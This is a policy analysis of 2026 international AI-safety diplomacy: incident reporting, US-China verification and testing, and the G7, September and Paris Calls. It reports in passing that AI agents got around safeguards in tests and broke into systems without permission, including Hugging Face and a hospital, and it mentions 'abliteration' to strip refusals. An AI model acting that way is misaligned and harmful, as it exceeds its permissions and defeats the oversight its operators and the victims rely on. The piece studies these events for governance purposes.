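Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all asked the UN Security Council for better reporting of AI incidents on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their speeches. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Altman asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", as well as common tests for misuse and loss of control.

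The proposals would treat the hospital case differently. Under a broad common definition of the kind Bengio wants, both countries could recognise it as an incident. Altman's channels could carry details of the flaw to other hospitals, perhaps before an agent attacked them. Amodei's system might not cover it, because a few stolen records pose little threat to global security. A narrow trigger would produce fewer false alarms and might be easier for rival states to accept, but it would also exclude many near misses that developers could learn from.

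They also differ on what should accompany reporting. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, while OpenAI stressed that its proposed standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) explains that each country would decide whether to write the standards into law. That makes the plan easier for countries to join, and it also suits OpenAI, which would need a licence under Bengio's proposal.

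OpenAI's plan is the most detailed on how the work would start. The company wants AI safety institutes, led by the American one, to develop the standards. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026) that the standards would cover incidents in tests as well as in the real world (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). They would therefore cover the Hugging Face break-in whether or not the model was considered to be in use.

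Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, went further and suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A trace would let defenders see how the attack on the hospital worked, but it could also contain working attack code, passwords and patients' data, so someone would have to edit it before wide release.

Costa Rica proposed making progress on compatible incident reporting before the 2027 UN Dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. The signatories of the Paris Call promised stronger early warning, ABC Color reports.

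### Objections, and what other industries do

Companies may fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. The United States reduced this fear in aviation by separating reporting from punishment. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. If they promptly report an unintentional violation, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. But the protection excludes accidents and crimes, and Bengio told the Security Council that the AI agents' actions that summer would have been crimes if a person had committed them.

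A similar scheme for AI would therefore suit near misses better than serious incidents such as a break-in at a hospital, where a legal duty to report makes more sense. Dixon and Frase (2025) favour a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in *AI Incidents*. Reports from outsiders are especially useful when a company would prefer to keep quiet. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, including one at RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

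States have their own reasons to stay silent, since a warning can reveal that a country's hospitals run insecure software or that its leading company can't contain its AI agents. In aviation, governments accept some of this exposure. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the home countries of its airline, designer and manufacturer, and the investigation aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. But a computer break-in is much easier to hide than a crash, and intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them. Governments would probably be more willing to disclose an attack than the flaw it exploited.

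A broad scheme could also bury serious warnings under trivial ones. For example, the OECD's monitor classed Amodei's speech at the New Delhi summit as an AI hazard because he had warned of future harm (*Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities*, 2026). Cybersecurity agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate, so they sort them by urgency and issue alerts about only a few. An AI scheme could likewise collect reports of many kinds of incident but alert other governments only to those above an agreed severity level.

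Even well-sorted reports can mislead people who count them. Santoro points out that a rise in incidents may mean that AI systems fail more often, people report more failures, or more people use AI. If agents cause 40 break-ins during a million tasks one year and 80 during four million the next, the number has doubled but the rate has halved. Regulators of self-driving cars can divide crashes by miles driven, but nobody has comparable figures for most other uses of AI. This is a serious problem for ministers who want to know whether AI is becoming safer, but it matters much less to the hospital in Country B, which needs the warning whether or not such break-ins are becoming rarer.

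## Which projects can the United States and China share?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of AI incidents. It is the most specific AI project the two governments have agreed on, though they have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer a call. They could also work together fairly safely on common procedures and on ways to check each other's claims about AI. Jointly testing whether a model helps people build weapons would be much harder, because the tests contain secrets.

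### Why rivals share dangerous technology

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before, usually because both gained from it. Bucknall and colleagues collect several cases, but none fits AI very well.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough to catch cheating. The 1988 measurements, called the Joint Verification Experiment, helped to resolve these doubts, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Nothing about AI is as easy to measure as the yield of an explosion, and two competent institutes can get different scores for the same model. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas the two governments owned the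 bombs they tested. The United States and the Soviet Union had also already agreed on a limit to check, and governments still lack one for AI.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the United States was safer if the Soviets had good locks. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a government could likewise share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without approval.

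But some safety techniques make AI more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This reduces harmful answers and also makes the product better. In addition, no one yet has a lock for AI that is reliable enough to be worth giving away.

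Rivals built the International Space Station by pooling money and skills for something neither wanted to pay for alone. Leading AI companies, by contrast, can pay for their own research, and they compete for the same customers. The station also offers little evidence about cooperation with China, which is not a partner. Since 2011 the US Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent because the United States, China and Russia are all members, but by 2024 it was nine years behind schedule.

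Scientists have found it easier to cooperate than governments have. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the UK in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. The two countries' experts can evidently work on the same problems, so the harder question is what their governments are willing to reveal.

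### How a joint project can backfire

According to Bucknall and colleagues, a government faces four risks when it works with a rival on AI safety. The research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help the rival more, reducing any lead the government has. It might expose secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. Or it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The table applies these risks to the four kinds of work the paper examines.

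| | Raises abilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely | If a check uncovers something new | Inspectors may learn about chips and security | A hidden flaw could fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Very little | Very little | Little, if they avoid sensitive subjects | No access to systems, but states can bend standards their way |
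| Shared infrastructure | Somewhat, because many tools have general uses | Less likely, because all partners get the same tools | If it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; hidden flaws |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirectly | Through methods for drawing out abilities | Especially in tests on weapons and hacking | If testers get access to models |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. Protocols carry little risk because both sides mostly write down what they already know. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has also published safety commitments that leading Chinese developers signed, and other companies signed commitments at the Seoul summit. Officials could compare the two sets without seeing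 any company's models.

Governments and companies often use standards to favour their own products, so talks on an AI safety standard could turn into a dispute over whose industry it benefits. Protocols also do little by themselves, since a common definition of a serious incident does not oblige anyone to report one.

Shared infrastructure varies more in risk. Some of it is harmless, such as the public software that the British and Singaporean institutes wrote for running tests. A shared computing centre is riskier because a partner could use it to build something dangerous or tamper with it. But the centre would also help each side notice what the other was doing, and engineers could try out verification methods there before anyone relied on them in a treaty.

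### Why weapons tests are hard to share

To test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, specialists have to write and answer questions about the steps that defeat most would-be attackers. A good set of questions is therefore a guide to the hardest parts of the job. Hacking tests have a similar problem. To test whether a model could shut down the American power grid, US officials would have to describe the grid in detail, and a Chinese partner would learn where it was weak.

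The methods that testers use to draw out a model's best performance also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which developers have since put into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A government that shared a new method could help its rival build better AI. Even a score alone could help a military programme that wanted a model to be good at hacking, because the programme could use the test to measure its progress.

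The United States and China could jointly test models for false or biased answers without exposing anything sensitive. They could also write a test together without giving each other access to their models. But they would learn the least about severe risks from the tests that are easiest to share.

The United States and China could run sealed tests, in which one side supplies the questions, the other supplies the model, and a computer releases only the result. Early trials suggest that this can keep the questions private. The side supplying the questions would still need proof that the tested model was the same one that customers or soldiers used.

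Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in any of the four areas, though they say that someone should. This limits what a government can conclude from their ranking. A shared glossary of AI terms carries almost no risk but may achieve almost nothing, while a joint test on biological weapons could leak valuable information and still be worthwhile if it prevented an epidemic. They also based their judgements on reasoning about each area and did not estimate how likely a leak would be.

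### How one country could check another's claims

Verification means confirming or refuting a specific claim, whereas an evaluation tries to discover something new. For example, an evaluator might ask what data a company used to train its model. A verifier would take the company's answer and check whether it was true. Rivals can share verification more easily because they can agree in advance on what the inspectors will learn. At a meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics recommended verification as a subject for joint work.

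Computing power is probably the easiest thing to check. In an invented example, two countries promise to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An inspector visits a data centre with 10,000 chips, each of which can do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second,

so they would need 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to cross the threshold. The inspector can work this out from the number of chips, their type and how long they ran, without looking at the model.

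The inspector also has to know that there isn't a second data centre and that, as the company says, the chips were answering customers' questions during the twelve days and not training a model. Spot checks on chip shipments could help with the first problem. For the second, engineers might have to build a recording device into the chips, which would require detailed knowledge of their design. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and China is trying to build its own, so neither would happily share its designs. Some proposals instead use a separate device that works with any chip.

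A rival that helped design the device could also hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They were less hopeful about formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, because existing methods could not handle language models.

A well-designed verification system can still fail for political reasons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much the others could see. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

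The main objection to a joint verification project is that it would produce tools for an agreement that neither government wants. The two countries have no shared limit on AI training for the tools to check, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But the tools would take years to develop, and a government that changed its mind after a disaster would need them quickly. The research is cheap compared with building a frontier model, so it is a reasonable precaution even if a treaty never comes.

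### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese presidents first put AI on the agenda of a meeting between them in 2023, and their governments have held few talks on it since.

| Meeting | Agreed | Only discussed, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No specific project | Risks of AI; further talks |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses |
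| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | To set up a dialogue between governments | Which subjects it would cover |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | What an incident is; who answers |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | More "guardrails", and human control of major military action, by the American account | Nearly all details |

The United States and China easily agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted to leave it to a machine. Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but what the White House published at the time mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. The difference matters because software that ranks incoming threats could strongly influence a president who still makes the final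 choice.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both worried about terrorists and criminal gangs using AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from such groups, as DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* reports, but the governments have not published one.

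The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead both, and they held the dialogue's first session between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Days later, Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and agreed on the incident channel. The two governments described this in nearly the same terms, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) show.

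The White House said that Trump and Xi would both call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is minor, but it shows why readers should be careful with either side's account of what the other has accepted.

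The link to trade gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior officials with direct access to the presidents, but a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks. China has cut off a channel before, suspending a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but then rarely used it. A working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

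The AI channel needs clear rules before it can work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count as an incident. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is also unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that a break-in by an American company's AI agents was an accident. A government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. To be believed, American officials might have to hand over some of the agents' logs, which could reveal how the model works.

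In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They would be sharing protocols, which is much less sensitive than testing a model together. The governments have not announced that any such exchange took place.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that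 China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), KJZZ called this a new position for him but found no information about what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The dialogue's next exchange was due by the end of November. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' own meeting, and by early December neither government had announced a separate session.

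### Two positions on global rules

The two governments disagree much more about global institutions than about talking to each other. They set out their views on 23 September 2026, when France convened a UN Security Council meeting where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that fears of losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He urged governments to build up their own expertise and institutions, and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also promoted open-source models and warned against technology cliques and powers that seek "digital hegemony".

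China wants the United Nations at the centre of any global system for governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry repeated this after the Washington summit while praising the dialogue with the United States. China has also proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States would probably distrust a body that its main rival designed, and it already opposes much weaker UN arrangements, such as the scientific panel.

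The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives a longer version of the Chinese case. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and most contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. They argue that AI risks cross borders so easily that no country can control them alone, and they propose a framework centred on the UN. They also say that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made cooperation harder. The US government sees the controls as protecting its lead, so it is unlikely to trade them for a safety project.

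China's support for strong rules is also in some tension with its support for open models, which regulators cannot recall after release. Chinese officials could reply that open models prevent a few American companies from controlling the technology. The two countries could still usefully work together on safety methods for open models, because criminals in either country can download the models.

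Chinese scholars tend to be more optimistic about cooperation than American ones. A centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects "promising" after the May summit and thought the meeting had put AI issues into a more practical framework. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told DawatMedia24 that AI's global reach makes some cooperation unavoidable. He expected the talks to extend to jobs and youth employment. Both countries share these concerns, but neither government needs the other's help to train its young people.

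The two positions still overlap on several practical points. The United States accepts an exchange of best practices, which is also among the least risky forms of cooperation. China wants emergency mechanisms, and the incident channel is one. Neither project requires the United States to accept a regulator or China to open its laboratories. Chan thinks Trump can approve such talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, China catching up might make the talks harder to continue.

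### Would a ban on AI-made biological weapons work?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support. He gave the example of a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Xinhua reported. An epidemic could spread to the country that started it, so even hostile governments have a reason to want the ban. They could also agree on it without settling their disputes over trade, censorship or chips.

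Most governments, including those of the United States and China, have already joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits states from developing biological weapons by any method. Since 2004, the UN Security Council has also required all states to outlaw such work by terrorists and other private groups. A new sentence about AI would add little to these duties unless it specified what governments should do about AI models.

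The convention has also had problems with compliance. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared the checks would expose military and commercial secrets. Checking whether a state laboratory had used AI to help design a weapon would be harder. Designing a vaccine may involve asking a model many of the same questions, and the only record may be a log that the laboratory can delete.

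Amodei seems to have recognised this problem, since he also asked for ways to assess models and verify commitments. Governments could, for example, promise that no company in their country would release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. This would be easier to verify than a promise about work in secret laboratories, because outsiders can test a released model. But checks would be easier for the United States, whose officials can download and test China's open models without permission. China would need access to closed American models, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it is prepared to bar foreigners from the best ones. Sealed tests could reduce this imbalance if both sides trusted the computer running them.

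Governments could also check a later step. Someone who wants to build a virus from a design usually needs DNA, and many laboratories order it from specialised companies. Bengio and colleagues list worldwide screening of these orders among the priorities in the Singapore Consensus. A joint project could test the screening by sending companies disguised orders for harmless fragments that ought to raise an alarm. In an invented example, a company misses 5% of suspicious orders. If inspectors send it 50, the chance that at least one gets through is

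1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

so they would have a 92% chance of discovering that its screening leaks. The test would miss a government that made DNA in its own laboratories, and small machines that let users make it themselves would weaken it further. But it would cost very little, and neither country would have to show the other its models or its knowledge of weapons.

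## Do smaller groups of countries agree on more?

Smaller groups of countries don't reliably agree on more. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, goes into much more detail about frontier models than the declaration that 90 countries endorsed at New Delhi. But it sets no deadlines, and only one of the leading developers comes from a country that signed. The G7 in June and a group of about 20 countries in September made less specific attempts that year.

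A small group does have an advantage. Every government that negotiates a text can object to a sentence, so a demanding clause faces more possible objections in a large group. In an invented example, each government has a 5% chance of rejecting a clause, independently of the others. The chance that nobody rejects it is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74% for 6 governments, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% for 20, and 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 1% for 90.

However, some governments are more likely to object than others. The United States opposes global governance of AI, so the US and one other country might find it harder to agree on international oversight than fifty countries without the US. The Seoul summit also doesn't fit the rule that smaller groups agree on more, since the larger ministers' meeting named severe risks and the smaller leaders' meeting did not.

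### The G7 at Evian

Before France hosted the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in June, a Canadian official expected the leaders to issue separate statements on particular issues instead of a full communiqué, according to Global News' *Canada and France to deepen intelligence exchanges, Carney says in Paris*. Peter Boehm, a Canadian senator who had represented two prime ministers at six G7 summits, thought President Trump was a large part of the reason, and saw little point in seeking consensus if it meant watering down the text until it lost credibility. On this view, even a group of seven was too large to agree on a common text because it included the United States.

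Days before the summit, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Newsday (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers. The models stayed offline for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

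On 17 June the G7 leaders met the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said there was a consensus on finding a way to "align standards between the democracies". Gomez mentioned economic gains, child safety and cyber threats. Of these, only cyber threats are a severe risk, and the consensus he described is still far from an agreed standard.

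The G7 could make a bargain that the other two groups can't. The United States could promise trusted partners steady access to its best models if they adopt the same rules on testing and security. Common rules would also cover most leading developers, since six of the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded in July come from G7 countries. But the United States can grant or withdraw access on its own, so the other members have little to offer in return.

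### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries backed it, including Finland, Norway, Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, reports that more than twenty did and that France did not sign.

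The signatories were responding to incidents that summer in which, they wrote, AI systems had got around safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real systems without permission. Their most ambitious idea was that UN member states should explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, such as for testing a model before release, and enable verification, perhaps by helping inspectors check how much computing power a developer had used. It would also bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

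A threshold that only triggers a meeting could be easier to agree on than one that obliges a government to stop its own companies. If a new model could break into a power grid without human help, for example, governments would meet to hear the evidence and discuss what to do. The developer's home government could still refuse to act, but other countries would at least know about the model and could start protecting their own grids.

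Someone would first have to notice that the model had crossed the threshold. The people best placed to do so work for the developers or for governments that can test unreleased models, and most of them are in the United States and China. Karadeglija names neither country among the signatories, and Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without American help, the institution might not learn about a dangerous model until the company announced it.

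Signing also committed governments to very little. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, but he also said that Canada was investing $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, three times what it plans to spend on expanding its AI Safety Institute. Karadeglija reports that Carney had also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, and that Solomon had met his counterparts afterwards.

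### What the Paris Call contains

President Macron chaired the meeting on 9 November that ended with the Paris Call, which governments and companies both signed. The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments in support of a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Companies had already made promises about severe risks at Seoul, but in a text of their own.

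The full text, which the Dutch government published, has three main commitments. The first is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks the signatories named are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

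A repository like this could be very useful because companies often warn that their models are dangerous without giving outsiders enough information to judge. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* suggests that comparable results would help outsiders assess these warnings. But results on weapons and hacking are often too sensitive to publish, so the repository is likely to have the least information on the risks that the signatories singled out. They also didn't say who would run it or pay for it.

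The signatories gave the Network a supporting role, recognising that it can help make test methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. Only two of its ten members, France and Canada, signed the Paris Call. Two other signatories, Finland and the Netherlands, belong to the EU, which takes part in the Network through the European Commission. No signatory's institute led any of the joint testing exercises. The six countries are therefore relying on expertise that is mostly in other countries, although the Network's other members are free to help.

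Developers' firmest promise under the second commitment, on responsibility, was to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including models in training and internal use, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The promise doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers acknowledged the related problem of "abliteration", in which someone alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promised no particular remedy. Each company still decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to shut down.

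Developers were more guarded about outside testing. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and even then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets a company keep its existing arrangements for outside testing, or argue that testing isn't appropriate if it has none.

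The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The force of this promise depends on the country, since it requires nothing where there are no such standards. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents, and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other signs of coming harm. They did not set up a warning system, but they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Governments were firmer about whistleblowers, committing to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

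Even the published copies differ on whether verification is among the areas in which the signatories urgently wanted results. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The omission may be a drafting error, but verification is the hardest item on the list to deliver.

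### Who signed and who only attended

The Canadian copy lists these signatories:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The Dutch government lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These are the nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the list probably includes countries that attended but did not sign. Japan, at least, has said that it did not sign.

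*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the participant list included no official representative of the EU, which has the most detailed binding rules on frontier models.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that international cooperation on AI security was essential. But her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that Japan would not sign because it was too early to favour any specific approach, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Takaichi also said that Japan wanted to host an international AI summit as soon as possible.

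The United Kingdom's absence is more surprising, because it coordinates the Network, its institute helped lead all three joint exercises, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, reports that Andy Burnham thanked Macron for his work and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. It also describes Burnham's plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027, but does not mention the declaration.

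Britain and Japan stayed out of the Paris Call while planning meetings of their own. France had also stayed out of the September Call, seven weeks before it produced the Paris text. A government that hopes to broker the main agreement may prefer not to commit to another country's draft. This is a guess about motives, and Canada signed both calls despite having its own idea for an international board. If the guess is right, having many small groups makes it harder for any one of them to grow.

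### Comparing the three

| | G7 at Evian | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 7, with the EU | About 20 | 6 |
| Most specific idea | Aligned standards among democracies | An institution with three jobs | A public repository; means to shut down a model |
| Deadlines | None that Gomez mentioned | None reported | None |
| Means of checking | None that Gomez mentioned | The proposed institution | National authorities; outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
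| Leading developers covered, out of nine | Six, through their home countries | None, through the signatories named in reports | Three, by their own signatures |

The last row counts the developers that the Future of Life Institute graded. This count makes the G7 look somewhat better than it should, because a government can regulate a company in its territory but hasn't necessarily agreed to do so. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic signed although their home government didn't, so whether they keep their promises depends mostly on their own goodwill.

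The Paris Call has the fewest states and the most detail, as the argument for small groups predicts. At the larger New Delhi summit, governments only took note of the Trusted AI Commons and its shared tools, while the Paris signatories agreed to create a repository with some of the same contents. The smaller group made the stronger promise, but neither group set a budget or date.

Size may not be the reason for the difference. France left weapons and loss of control out of the Paris summit's statement, then included both in the Paris Call 21 months later. Between the two, the group shrank from 58 countries to six, but AI agents also broke into several organisations' computers, and the 20 or so countries behind the September Call wrote about those break-ins too. At Bletchley, 28 countries warned of catastrophic harm, although the group was not small and no incident had prompted the warning.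 Larger groups have done better on deadlines, since the Seoul ministers at least set a date for proposals on risk thresholds.

### What a small group loses

The most practical drawback of a smaller group is that it covers fewer companies and countries. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Dutch hospital, both OpenAI and the Netherlands would already have endorsed sharing information about it promptly, but if the agent were Google's, neither Google nor the US government would have signed anything in Paris. The repository has the same gap, because buyers comparing models will also want results for Google's and the main Chinese ones.

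The six countries have less than 2% of the world's population, and all are rich. Sierra Leone's leader attended but isn't on the Canadian list, while the September Call included South Africa and Turkey. The objection that such a small group lacks legitimacy hardly matters for a technical format for test results, which anyone can adopt or ignore, but it matters a great deal if the group wants to decide how much risk the rest of the world should accept, or who should pay when an American model causes damage in Africa.

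Supporters can reply that a group may start small and expand, and the Paris Call is open to new signatories, but countries need a reason to join. A public repository doesn't give them one, because it is equally useful to those who don't sign. A fast, confidential warning system would be a stronger incentive, because its members could limit it to governments they trust. Access to the best models would be stronger still, but only the United States and its companies can offer that.

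A smaller group doesn't solve the enforcement problem either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the Paris Call. But he expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up, because voluntary promises had failed before. Canada could address that concern by passing its own law, regardless of who else had signed.

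### Plans for 2027

Britain wants to take the subject to a group that includes the main AI powers. In September, Burnham proposed to use the UK's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

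- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims overlap heavily with the Paris Call, so six countries have already accepted something like them. The first is much harder because nobody knows how to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that, on the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute warned there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Governments can endorse human control as a principle, but making it a condition for release would require tests that don't yet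 exist.

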